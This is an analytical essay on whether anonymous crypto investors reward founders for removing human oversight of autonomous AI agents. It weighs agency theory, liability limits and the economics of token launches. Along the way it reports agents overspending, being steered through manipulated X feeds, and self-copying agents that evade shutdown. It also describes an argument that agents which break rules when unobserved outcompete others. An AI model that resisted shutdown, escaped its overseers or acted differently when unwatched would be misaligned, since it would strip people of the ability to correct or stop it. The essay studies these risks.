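# Whether investor demand rewards removing human checks from autonomous AI agents

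## How agent-run ventures raise money and where humans can step in

An agent-run venture is a business, fund or online project in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day decisions. The agent is software that takes a goal from a person and pursues it with little further instruction. It reads, writes, uses other programs and, if someone has given it the means, spends money. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues call the person or firm that deploys an agent its principal. They expect principals to want AI agents for the same reasons people hire human ones. The agent's time may cost less, the agent may do the job better, or the principal may prefer not to appear in the deal.

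Many of these ventures raise money by selling tokens, which are tradable units on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together. An early example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts on X raised the price of a joke coin. Others are ElizaOS, which began as ai16z, an investment fund headed by an agent, and the agents that developers launch through the platform Virtuals Protocol. The buyers are often anonymous. This kind of funding may reward founders for removing the people who could approve, correct or stop the agent. To judge whether it does, readers need to know how the money reaches the agent and where a person can still intervene.

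The sums involved are hard to estimate. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, counted 979 tokens in the field on 1 September 2026, with a combined value of $16.03 billion. But their count includes the blockchains and computing networks that agents run on, which account for about three quarters of the value they could classify. The median token was worth about $234,000.

### From launch to trading

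A venture starts with an operator, the person or team that sets up the agent. The operator picks a language model, writes the agent's standing instructions, connects the plugins it will act through (such as a social media account or a trading service) and gives it a crypto wallet. The wallet is essentially a cryptographic key, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whoever has the key controls the funds. Software can therefore hold money directly, whereas a bank would want a verified human behind the account.

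Setting up an agent on Virtuals takes a handful of commands. According to Privy, which supplies the wallets, the operator first registers the agent, which creates its wallet. The operator then uses a browser to approve a "signer", a separate key the agent uses to authorize payments, and adds funds by card or transfer. The operator can also give the agent an email address and virtual payment cards. Issuing a token is an optional last step. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026) points out that an agent can hold funds, trade and do paid work without one, so a founder who issues a token has chosen a way of raising money.

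Issuing an agent token is cheap, and a person need not do it. OpenServ lets agents launch their own tokens, earn fees from the trading and spend those fees on computing power. Clanker, another launch service, lets an AI bot deploy and manage a token after a one-line prompt. What buyers get varies widely. The Block's *What are AI agent tokens?* (2026) says that tokens can give buyers access to the agent's services, a share of its revenue and votes on its development, but that many work in practice as memecoins, which people buy for their association with a joke, character or trend, usually with no claim on any income. Coin Bureau warns that, whatever their status under securities law, the tokens do not automatically carry shares in a company, ownership of the software or an enforceable claim on revenue.

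Insiders usually get to buy an agent's token before the public does. An older launch guide from Virtuals Protocol advised operators to buy their planned share of the supply, then tell friends and investors, and only then announce the agent on X. Buying early matters because the price starts very low. According to figures from Pear by Virtuals, a project on the platform, a creator who spent 2,000 VIRTUAL (the platform's currency; about $3,000 at the time) at launch got 24.8% of the new token's supply.

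Once strangers are trading the token, money can reach the treasury, the pool of assets that the agent or its operators hold and trade. Some of it comes from trading fees. The standard Virtuals launch takes 1% of each trade and normally passes 70% of that to the creator, according to Coin Bureau, and the creator can route it to the agent's wallet. A million dollars of trading thus yields $7,000. DeFiprime's *The AI Agent Economy Onchain* describes one agent whose token fees went straight to its wallet, after which the agent deployed its own contract to lock up the proceeds. The venture can also sell its own stock of tokens or count them as an asset. Fee income depends on how much people trade and the value of the stock depends on what they will pay for the token, but neither depends directly on whether the agent does useful work. A venture with no customers can therefore still have an income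 for as long as people stay interested in its token.

### A bonding curve in numbers

Most launch platforms set the first prices with a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy tokens and lowers it as they sell. Buyers trade against the formula, so a new token needs no other seller and no bank to make a market. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the parameters of the simple version used by Pump.fun, a launch site on the Solana blockchain. The curve starts with 30 units of Solana's currency, SOL, that exist only as a number in the formula, and 1,073 million tokens, some of which are also notional. The product of the two quantities must stay constant. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) derives the form of the resulting price, which is (30 + x)² divided by that constant when buyers have paid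 in x SOL. The price therefore rises faster as more money comes in.

Suppose three people each spend 10 SOL, one after another, with no fees. Market capitalization is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens, here one billion.

| | Tokens received (millions) | SOL paid in so far | Market capitalization (SOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any purchase | – | 0 | 28 |
| First buyer | 268 | 10 | 50 |
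| Second buyer | 161 | 20 | 78 |
| Third buyer | 107 | 30 | 112 |

The token's capitalization is 28 SOL before anyone buys and 112 SOL once buyers have paid in 30. At that point the first buyer's holding is worth 30 SOL at the quoted price, but selling it pushes the price down, so the seller collects 20. That leaves 10 SOL in the curve for the two other buyers, who paid in 20 between them. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, states the general rule: the real SOL in the curve caps what sellers can take out, and early profit is a transfer from later buyers.

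When buyers have put in about 85 SOL, the token "graduates" to an ordinary trading pool. By then the formula gives a capitalization of about 411 SOL, nearly five times what buyers have put in. Few tokens get that far. Marino and colleagues found that 4,338 of the 655,770 tokens created on pump.fun in September 2025 graduated. In the 88 hours that Gafarov recorded a year later, 53% of the launches with complete records never held more than 1 SOL. Virtuals works the same way in its own currency, and its tokens graduate at 42,000 VIRTUAL.

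The money in the curve also does not belong to the venture. In the example above, buyers spent 30 SOL, and a pump.fun creator, who receives 0.3% of each trade, would have earned 0.09 SOL. A founder gets larger sums only by attracting much more trading or by selling tokens bought early. An announcement that an agent is worth millions of dollars is therefore weak evidence of how much investors have given it to spend.

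### The human checks

A human check is any point where a person can approve, block, reverse or stop what the agent does. Six kinds recur in agent-run ventures.

| Check | Who usually holds it | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving posts | The operator | Errors, abuse and false claims reach the public before anyone has read them |
| Signing transactions | The operator, or several people with joint keys | Payments go out at machine speed, and nobody can call them back |
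| Spending limits | The operator sets them; the wallet software enforces them | A single mistake can cost the whole treasury |
| Choosing the model and plugins | The operator, within what suppliers offer | Nobody can replace a faulty part or change the agent's instructions |
| Power to pause | The operator and the hosting company | A fault or an attack runs on until the money is gone |
| Votes by token holders | Holders, where the token's contracts provide for votes | Holders lose their only formal say, if they had one |

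When a token's price follows attention, the agent's posts are most of the product, so a person who edits them can influence the price. This gives post approval more weight than it appears to have, since it looks like the least significant of these interventions.

Signing has changed most in recent years. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), the original accounts on Ethereum, the blockchain that popularized programmable contracts, each had one private key, whose holder had to sign every transaction. An operator who wanted an agent to act alone had to hand over that key. Newer accounts can run code that accepts a second key with narrower powers. The paper models this as a rule that takes the agent, the proposed transaction and the current state of the ledger and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the rule uses the ledger's current state, the result can depend on how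 much the agent has already spent or whether its key has expired. A founder can then stop signing each payment and keep control through a limit set once. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that agents commonly transact without approval for each payment, but most deployments have spending limits and a list of permitted actions.

Where a spending limit is set matters as much as its size, because a limit outside the agent still applies if someone tricks the agent into trying to overspend. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, documentation from a firm that keeps crypto assets for companies, states that its payment agent has no cap in its own code. Instead, each company sets policy rules outside the agent, such as a maximum per purchase, a budget, a list of approved vendors and human approval for large amounts. The agent's account balance is the final limit. Circle, which issues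 the dollar-linked token USDC, likewise lets users set daily or monthly limits and keeps the keys away from the agent.

Virtuals, by contrast, released agent wallets before the controls that would limit their spending. Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide* says the creator owns the wallet and can revoke the agent's signer at any time, but once a signer is in place, the agent pays for things without approval for each action. The guide marks spending policies, lists of permitted recipients and rate limits "coming soon", and Privy's version carries the same label. An operator who follows the standard steps therefore ends up with an agent that can spend its whole balance. Because the standard setup never included a spending check, such a founder should not be counted as having chosen to remove one for the sake of investors. An agent without such a check can lose all its money, as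 Lobstar Wilde did when, according to The Block, it misread some data and sent its entire treasury to a user of X.

Choosing an agent's model and plugins is a less visible way to control it. An operator who can rewrite the agent's instructions can direct its transactions without signing them, which is why Coin Bureau tells buyers to find out who controls the code, the upgrades and the operating funds. Some other powers would not usually be called checks. For example, Clanker has token creators name an "admin address" that can redirect trading fees to a new recipient, so whoever holds it can cut off the agent's income.

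Qu and colleagues describe four levels of agent, and the human power to pause an agent weakens as the levels rise. At the lowest level, a human sponsor pays the bills and can end the agent by stopping a process or revoking a password. At the second, the agent earns at least as much as it costs to run, but anyone who controls its host machine can still switch it off, however much money it has. At the third, the agent rents new machines and copies itself, and it survives if it starts copies faster than others can shut them down. At the highest level, it can also rewrite its own code and tactics when platforms try to block it. Qu and colleagues treat the upper levels as a near-term possibility. They expect the first such agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a kind of tax, since developers want the income. With a shared wallet, the developer can still stop the agent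 by withdrawing the money.

A founder can also deliberately give up the ability to stop an agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their own keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. Nobody, including the deployer, can extract those keys, so nobody can sign in the agent's place. Responsibility is spread across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop the agent. The paper still includes a principal who sets the agent's objective and takes the surplus, so a founder can give up control and keep the income.

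Token sellers mention votes more than any other check on agents, though votes probably constrain agents least. Shen and colleagues read the descriptions of 750 projects and found that 91 mentioned governance, voting or proposals. In 44 of these, the same sentence also named an agent, and about half of the 44 meant only that the token gave its holders a vote. Eleven described rules that limit what agents may do. Even a binding vote takes far longer than a transaction, so holders can change an agent's mandate but can hardly stop a bad payment in time.

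### Removed, hidden or never needed

A venture that advertises an agent with no human in charge may have removed its human checks, or it may have kept them and hidden the fact. It may also have an agent that could never have run the business alone, with a person doing the work behind the character. Buyers see much the same thing in each case: posts, a wallet address and a stream of transactions. The ledger shows which key signed a payment, but not whether a program or a person used the key.

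These cases look alike to buyers but carry different risks. Removing a check exposes the treasury to the agent's errors and to anyone who can manipulate it. Concealing a check leaves the agent as safe as before but misleads buyers, who also risk the hidden person taking the money. If the agent could never act alone, buyers are backing an unnamed human performer, and the agent's judgement matters little. The Block notes that some people in the industry suspect humans of secretly controlling certain successful agents, but that suspicion doesn't show how common the practice is. Few buyers can check. Shen and colleagues found no public code repository for 615 of the 979 tokens they studied, and published code would not reveal who holds a key. Secure hardware can certify which program it is running, but not who wrote the program's instructions or who can send it messages.

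A high price for a supposedly autonomous agent shows, at most, that buyers like the idea of autonomy, not that its founder gave anything up to get that price.

### What anonymity changes

Anonymous capital is money from buyers whom neither the venture nor its other backers can identify. If an agent defrauds someone, the victim can pursue the operator, if one can be found, or the treasury, if any money is left in it, but cannot find the people who funded the agent. Those people also have little reason to supervise it, since they can sell their holdings in seconds, and they have no formal role that would let them ask for accounts or insist on a new safeguard.

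The number of buyers is hard to determine. Marino and colleagues counted 2.6 million trader addresses on pump.fun in one month, but noted that there were probably fewer people, since one trader may use several wallets. Gafarov identified 23,710 groups of wallets that acted in a coordinated way, but did not claim that any group had a single owner. A founder may therefore not know who is backing the venture, and backers cannot rule out that the early demand comes from the founder.

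Operators can be just as hard to identify. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* reports that Clanker's developer was anonymous until May 2025, when others exposed the person as a former employee of another crypto project who had siphoned $350,000 from its team. Wu observes that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent but are hard to apply to anonymous developers on decentralized infrastructure. Anonymity also changes the value of human checks. The key that lets an operator stop a bad payment also lets a dishonest one empty the treasury, so buyers who cannot tell whether the operator is honest have a sensible reason to want the key destroyed.

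### The founder's choice as an inequality

The considerations so far fit into one line. It is an illustration devised here, with invented numbers, and not a result from the literature. It assumes risk-neutral buyers, who value a gamble at its average outcome. For them, removing a check raises what they will pay when

c + a + l > θ × Δp × L

The left side contains the gains. The venture saves c in cost and delay by doing without the person. Buyers pay an autonomy premium, a, because they believe no human directs the agent, and l is any legal cost the venture avoids. On the right side, Δp is the added chance of a loss once the check is removed, L is the size of that loss, and θ is the share of it that buyers both bear and foresee. Buyers do not lower their bids for losses that fall on outsiders or that they fail to anticipate.

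If c = 100, Δp = 0.10, L = 3,000 and l = 0, with money in thousands of dollars, the added expected loss is $300,000.

| Case | Gain from removal | Loss that buyers count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, a = 0 | 100 | 300 | The check stays |
| θ = 0.3, a = 0 | 100 | 90 | The check goes |
| θ = 1, a = 250 | 350 | 300 | The check goes |

In this example, removing the human check saves a venture 100 and creates 300 of expected losses. If θ, the share of those losses that buyers both bear and foresee, is 0.3, buyers subtract only 90 from the saving and bid 10 more for the venture. The other 210 falls on other people or surprises the buyers. Without a premium, the venture removes the check whenever θ is below one third. Anonymity lowers θ because outsiders who are harmed cannot recover their losses from anonymous buyers. With the premium, buyers pay more even though they bear and foresee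 the whole loss, perhaps because they enjoy the spectacle or expect to resell to someone else who will pay the premium. Better disclosure of the risk would not change their minds.

The founder gains less than the increase in buyers' bids, because a higher bid reaches the founder only through fees and the founder's own tokens. Δp also need not be positive. If the person with the key is more likely to steal than the agent is to blunder, removing the check makes the venture safer, and buyers should pay more for that safety even if they place no premium on autonomy.

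The three main views of agent funding disagree about these terms. People who think investors reward removing human checks expect large savings, a large premium, and buyers who ignore much of the risk. Those who think investors pay for oversight put θ close to 1 and expect the losses to exceed any savings from removal. The third view is that buyers pay for a story they do not verify. In that case the premium is real but depends on what buyers believe, so a founder can collect it while keeping human control of the agent.

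## The view that investors reward removing human checks

Many promoters of agent tokens and many AI safety researchers expect money to go to AI agents that nobody supervises. The promoters use this as a selling point. The researchers worry that competition will put firms that keep people in charge at a disadvantage, even if nobody wants that outcome.

### The promoters' case

Delysium sells AI agents that its customers can trade on a bonding curve. Delysium's *Autonomy of AI Agents as Labor* describes agents that create value, manage assets and make decisions "without human oversight" or the need for a human intermediary. Agentium, a token that agents produce for themselves through computation, has no voting or other governance, which its website describes as "a feature, not a limitation". AgentChain reports that in early 2025 the agent Slyv launched a token, $FREDOM, to pay for its own computing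 power.

Sigil Wen, who built an agent called Automaton, argues that permissions now limit AI systems more than ability does. ChainCatcher reports Wen's complaint that current systems cannot buy servers, register domain names or deploy code without a person's permission. Wen designed Automaton to run without a human operator. But COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* notes that the creator keeps full rights to audit the agent, with no duty to step in.

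Nous Research, an AI developer, and engineers at Flashbots, a blockchain research group, make the most careful version of this case. They built TEE_HEE, an agent with its own X account. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* compares a supervised agent to a tightrope walker wearing safety ropes, which is not what the audience came to see. It calls an agent without proof of its independence "just a sophisticated puppet", and argues that a promise not to interfere means little, because a developer who has seen a password cannot prove that they have forgotten it. TEE_HEE therefore ran inside sealed hardware and changed the account passwords itself, and the hardware issued a certificate showing which code was running.

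Even so, TEE_HEE's builders kept two human checks. The program released the passwords to them after seven days, and they could unplug the machine at any time. They also issued no token, so the project shows what builders admire but doesn't show whether investors would pay for it.

Other people in the field are more cautious. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to make decisions from its ability to keep running when someone wants to stop it. A crypto wallet provides neither, since operators can still shut down the model or the servers. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes blockchains as the foundation for autonomous agents but also calls for human approval and emergency kill switches in critical infrastructure.

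### The fear in AI safety

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario in which firms gradually give up oversight. At first, people check the AI's work carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, firms drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and firms that refuse to do the same lose to their competitors.

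Hendrycks thinks this process meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI agents differ from one another, new agents resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Agents with weaker constraints tend to spread faster because they have more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and can also break the law when it expects not to be caught.

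A clean record could plausibly lead people to drop the checks, but it is weak evidence that the checks are unnecessary. If a check guards against a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each month, there is an 89% chance that a whole year will pass without one, so the check will look useless most of the time.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they cannot compete. They argue that investors have "powerful incentives" to fund firms that rely on AI workers, which can be copied for the price of computing power and never need rest. In this account, investors want growth, and oversight disappears because it slows growth. The argument requires large savings, but it does not require investors to pay a premium for autonomy itself.

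*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption could fail if AI damaged the economy that pays for its development, because investors might then have less money to put into it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain the pressure to remove human checks through two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". For these tasks, a firm gains by deploying AI without verification because it keeps the profit and spreads the risk over everyone else. But they advise investors to fund verification tools and firms in which people check the AI's work and take responsibility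 for it. Their model therefore supports the view that firms will be tempted to drop checks, but not the view that dropping them is the best investment.

*MemeEconomy* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents chose memes over many rounds in a simulated market, gives Hendrycks mixed support. As he would expect, every model tested chose harmful memes substantially more often when the researchers framed success as a matter of survival. Having content removed did not deter the agents. But the ethical agents earned higher returns overall, so the market did not reward the harmful choices.

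None of this shows that investors will pay more for an unsupervised agent. They will do so only if it is worth more to them, and there are four plausible reasons it might be. Removing a human check could save money, appeal to buyers' tastes, leave other people to bear any harm the agent causes, or protect buyers from a dishonest operator.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Crypto markets never close, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week each. The agent also has to wait for every approval, and the price may move in the meantime. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accepts that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

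Oversight may also become less useful over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to supervise them. A venture may then pay the same salary for a reviewer who catches fewer mistakes, which makes the reviewer easier to cut.

These are good reasons not to have a person approve everything, but they are weak objections to checking a few large actions. Suppose an agent makes 990 payments of $50 and ten of $20,000 each month, and each review costs $20. Reviewing all 1,000 payments costs $20,000, while reviewing only the ten large ones costs $200 and still covers 80% of the money. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, also relies on limits that people set in advance, since approving every action would defeat the purpose of delegating.

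Someone who tricks an agent could have it split a large payment into many small ones, so the limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. A trading agent's largest actions may also be its most urgent, such as selling everything during a crash at three in the morning. Removing a check could therefore save a lot for a trading fund but very little for a venture that rarely makes a big payment. The actual savings are hard to estimate because *AESP* found no existing system that had measured the delays and false alarms that human control causes.

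### Catering to what buyers overprice

Investors may also pay extra for a trait that does nothing for a business. Baker and Wurgler (2002), in *A Catering Theory of Dividends*, set out to explain why companies start and stop paying dividends, the regular cash payments that some make to shareholders. In a perfectly efficient market, the choice would not affect a company's share price. Their theory has three parts:

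- Some investors want shares that pay dividends, for reasons unrelated to the value of the business, and this demand rises and falls.
- Other traders cannot fully correct the resulting prices, because betting against them is risky and expensive.
- Managers notice the higher price and supply whatever investors currently favour.

Baker and Wurgler measured the "dividend premium" by comparing the ratio of market value to accounting value at companies that paid dividends with the same ratio at companies that did not. The previous year's premium explained 60% of the yearly variation in the rate at which companies started paying dividends. When that rate rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), dividend-paying shares returned nine percentage points a year less than other shares over the next three years.

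Agent tokens fit the second part of the theory especially well. On a bonding curve, people can sell only tokens they already hold, so a sceptic who owns none can't push the price down. Founders also have reason to care about the short-run price, but it has to matter a lot to them for removing the check to be worthwhile. In the earlier example with a premium of 250, removing the check raised buyers' bids by 50 but reduced the venture's underlying value by 200. If the premium later disappears, a founder comes out ahead only by selling more than 80% of their tokens before it does. This calculation ignores trading fees and assumes that the founder's sales don't lower the price.

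It is harder to say whether autonomy is a trait that attracts a premium. Baker and Wurgler think dividends attract one partly because investors sort companies by whether they pay a dividend and care less about the amount. Investors could sort agents in a similar way, by whether they are labeled "fully autonomous". But shareholders know whether they have received a dividend, while few token buyers can check a founder's claim to have given up control, so a founder can use the label without doing so.

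Something similar may happen in the stock market. Baker, Greenwood and Wurgler found in *Catering Through Nominal Share Prices* that managers keep share prices low when investors favour low-priced companies, possibly to make their firms look small. A company can lower its share price by splitting its shares, without changing the business.

Demand for dividends has risen and fallen, and demand for autonomy may do the same. If a few expensive accidents led buyers to prefer supervised agents, catering theory predicts that founders would restore human checks, or at least say they had.

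### Backers who cannot be made to pay

If a firm with $30,000 in assets causes $100,000 of harm, its victims can collect at most $30,000. The firm therefore has no more reason to prevent this accident than one that causes $30,000 of harm. Shavell (1986) uses these figures in *The Judgment Proof Problem* to show why people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care.

In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which reduces the chance of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for society minimizes

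x + p(x) × ℓ

where ℓ is the harm. An injurer who has assets y, worth less than ℓ, and who judges a gamble by its average result will instead minimize

x + p(x) × y

The injurer counts only y/ℓ of the harm. In the founder's inequality, θ is the share of a loss that buyers both bear and foresee, and it can be at most y/ℓ. With Shavell's figures, θ falls from 1 to 0.3.

Suppose that a human reviewer costs $5,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. The reviewer prevents $8,000 of expected harm a year, so hiring one is worth the cost. But the firm's owners save only $2,400, so they don't hire one.

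The owners' calculations assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so hiring the reviewer could free it from liability. Shavell shows that this reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the firm had $60,000, the reviewer would save it $4,800 under strict liability, which is too little to justify the cost, but $6,000 under negligence, which is enough. The incentive for agent-run ventures to hire a reviewer may therefore depend on whether courts consider it careless to run an agent without a person watching.

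Insurance does not easily solve the problem. If the firm with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of its premium would go toward losses it would not otherwise have to bear. Shavell (2005) later studied rules that require people to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance.

This argument does not apply to every kind of accident. Here is how it works for a venture with a treasury of $30,000, assuming that buyers foresee the risk:

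| Accident | Total loss | Paid from the treasury | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the whole treasury to a stranger | $30,000 | $30,000 | 1 |
| The agent defrauds outsiders, who recover what they can | $100,000 | $30,000 | 0.3 |
| The agent defrauds outsiders, who cannot reach the treasury | $100,000 | $0 | 0 |

Dari Mattiacci (2003) finds that the effect of limited assets depends largely on the kind of precaution, and human checks include different kinds. A spending limit mainly protects the token holders' own treasury, so they should want to keep it. Someone who reviews the agent's posts for fraud protects strangers, so holders have less reason to pay for that. The table leaves out the fall in a token's price after a scandal, which would raise θ in the two fraud cases. Still, holders cannot lose more than their tokens are worth unless someone can make them pay from their other assets.

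The problem also arises without AI or anonymous buyers, since shareholders in an ordinary company are not usually liable for its debts either. Anonymity makes a bigger difference when it also hides the founder.

### The person with the keys

The remaining reason is that people fear the operator will steal from them. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed eight people who had deployed agents on decentralized systems and analysed eight recorded talks from an industry summit. They found that trust was the main motivation. One developer said people trust such agents because the agents hold the private keys, "so it won't be dumped". Another said an agent that takes deposits must run in sealed hardware, because otherwise nobody can be sure it has no back door.

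This is probably the best argument for removing a human check, because it appeals to buyers who care about losses and have thought about them. The study itself is weaker evidence because it is small and the researchers found participants partly through one another. The interviewees also build agents rather than invest in them, so the study shows what some builders think buyers want.

The argument also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. "Dumping" usually means that insiders sell a large holding and crash the price. If the agent holds the treasury's keys, the founder cannot sell what is in the treasury, but can still sell tokens kept in a private wallet. Outsiders can also steal by manipulating what the agent reads, which sealed hardware does not prevent. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents launch tokens and breed new agents, attackers filled an agent's feed on X with posts about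 a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

An operator can steal only with the power to move money or rewrite the rules, which is separate from the power to stop the agent. A founder could give up the treasury's keys but keep a switch that only freezes payments. Buyers would then be safe from theft by that route, and someone could still halt a runaway agent. A founder could still abuse the switch, for instance by selling tokens just before freezing payments. Requiring several people to approve its use would reduce that risk.

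Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because a kill switch keeps people in control, which defeats the purpose of an agent that nobody has to trust. That is true of a switch that gives one person full control, but their interviewees suggest narrower designs. One proposed human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Another had added a switch to Spore.fun that automatically stops an agent once its token's market capitalization has fallen for two weeks. Nobody can use that switch to steal, but it responds to the token's price, not harm, so an agent that made money by defrauding people would keep running.

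One developer's team believed it was legally responsible for an agent's actions because it controlled whether the agent kept running, even though it had not launched the agent's token. A founder who reasons this way may want to give up even that control to protect themselves, regardless of what buyers think.

### What would count against the view

If investors reward the removal of human checks, the tokens of less supervised agents should have higher prices than those of similar agents with more supervision. The agents compared must have similar income, age and number of followers, because a famous agent's token may be expensive for other reasons. A token's price should also rise when its founder removes a check and fall when the founder adds one. Founders would also be likely to advertise the removal, since buyers cannot pay extra for a change they have not heard about.

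Advertising is the weakest evidence of the three, because a founder who has kept every key can advertise too. Price changes are stronger evidence, especially if they help to show why buyers are paying.

| Reason for paying more | What prices should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | The largest gains for agents that trade often, even if the founder says nothing | Equal gains for agents that rarely make a payment |
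| Catering | A jump at the announcement, then poor returns | No response to a well-publicized removal |
| Harm paid for by others | Gains from dropping checks that protect outsiders | Equal gains from dropping limits that protect the treasury |
| Fear of theft | Gains when the founder provably gives up the keys, above all if the founder is anonymous | Equal gains from an unproven promise |

Supervision is hard to measure because categories can hide differences in control. Xia and colleagues class agents as assistive, semi-automatic or automatic, but two automatic agents can differ in whether anyone can pause them. To test the view fairly, researchers would need to record who can move the money, who can change the instructions and who can stop the agent, and treat each as a separate check. They would also record whether founders who say they have given up control offer proof, as TEE_HEE's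 builders did. If buyers pay for the removal of human checks, that proof should be worth money, and founders who have it should be eager to show it.

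## The view that investors pay for oversight

Economists have long had a reason to doubt that removing human checks attracts investment. Investors know that the manager of a business may waste their money. They pay less for a share of the business when nobody can check on the manager, so a founder who wants to raise money does better by accepting supervision. Economists developed this argument for companies run by people, and it needs some adjustment to fit AI agents.

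### Why the founder pays for misuse

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with Adam Smith's remark that directors who manage other people's money will not watch it with "the same anxious vigilance" as partners watching their own. Jensen and Meckling trace the problem to the size of the owner's stake. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the company's money on a needlessly large office loses a dollar. An owner who has sold 5% of the shares loses only 95 cents, so he spends a little more, and the temptation grows as his stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling think that lost effort probably matters more than perks, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for profitable new projects.

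They call the resulting losses agency costs, which are the sum of:

- what investors spend on monitoring the manager;
- what the manager spends on "bonding", meaning guarantees of good behaviour such as a promise to have the accounts audited;
- the residual loss, which is the value that disappears despite both.

Monitoring in this sense includes budget limits and operating rules, so most of the human checks in an agent-run venture would count.

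The main result concerns who bears these costs. Investors who foresee the waste deduct it from the price before they buy. If the founder keeps a share α, and the company will be worth V′ once the founder's behaviour has changed, buyers pay (1 − α)V′ for the rest. The founder then has that payment plus the value of the retained shares:

(1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′

The founder therefore bears the whole fall in value, even though outsiders own part of the company. If a monitor can prevent the waste cheaply enough, the founder gains by agreeing to be monitored.

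In a hypothetical example, a venture is worth $1,000,000 if its founder runs it well. The founder could divert $200,000 of its money to private projects, and values each diverted dollar at 70 cents. A sole owner would not divert the money, since they would lose a dollar to gain 70 cents. After selling 40% of the venture, the founder loses only 60 cents per diverted dollar, and so diverts the full $200,000. A monitor could prevent this for $30,000.

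| Amounts in thousands of dollars | Venture's value | Buyers pay for 40% | Founder's remaining 60% | Founder's private benefit | Founder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, buyers foresee the diversion | 800 | 320 | 480 | 140 | 940 |
| Monitor | 970 | 388 | 582 | 0 | 970 |
| No monitor, buyers foresee nothing | 800 | 400 | 480 | 140 | 1,020 |

The founder is $30,000 better off with the monitor if buyers fully foresee the diversion. If they foresee none of it, the founder does best without a monitor, and buyers overpay by $80,000. The founder hires the monitor only if buyers foresee more than 62.5% of the loss. Whether investors pay for oversight therefore depends heavily on θ, the share of losses that buyers both bear and foresee.

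Founders of agent tokens can have small stakes. If the token's price fully reflected the treasury, a creator with 24.8% of the supply, as in the Pear by Virtuals example, would lose only about 25 cents for each dollar diverted from it. Buyers who consider this should strongly want a monitor.

Jensen and Meckling assume that outsiders' shares carry no votes. Outsiders can therefore discipline the manager only through the price they pay, which in principle token buyers with no say in the venture can also do. Jensen and Meckling also assume that outsiders get only money from ownership. Someone who enjoys owning part of a famous agent does not fit that assumption, and might pay a premium for autonomy that exceeds the discount for waste.

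The theory can apply to an AI agent, even though the agent has no use for a large office, because it requires only a gap between what the manager does and what would serve investors. An agent that misreads its data or obeys a stranger's instructions also causes a residual loss. Unlike a human manager, it has no career or savings at stake. D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, an essay on the website of the AI company Boardy, illustrates this with a case against Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but a tribunal made it pay. D'Souza concludes that people trust whoever bears the consequences and never the agent itself. He proposes AI systems that risk their own money and reputation, which is different from asking for more human checks.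 A deposit in an agent's wallet, which for now a person has to provide, could compensate victims, but it is unclear whether the prospect of losing it would make the software more careful.

Agency theory also accounts for buyers who fear theft by the founder. Jensen and Meckling count limits on a manager's own power as bonding, and a founder who destroys the treasury's keys is accepting such a limit. But the agent then controls the money, and the theory predicts that buyers will want limits on the agent too.

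### Separating proposals from approval

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, ask how organizations survive when decision-makers do not bear most of the financial results. They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the people responsible. The same people usually propose decisions and carry them out. Fama and Jensen hypothesize that when outsiders bear the risk, organizations last only if other people do the approving and monitoring.

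They see this pattern in large companies, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits. Each has some kind of board that can approve major decisions and hire, fire and pay the top managers. Auditors apply the same principle when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the payments.

| Step | Agent with human checks | Agent that acts alone |
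|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The agent | The agent |
| Approving | A person, or a rule that a person set | The agent |
| Carrying out | The agent | The agent |
| Monitoring | Someone who can pause or replace the agent | Nobody with the power to act |

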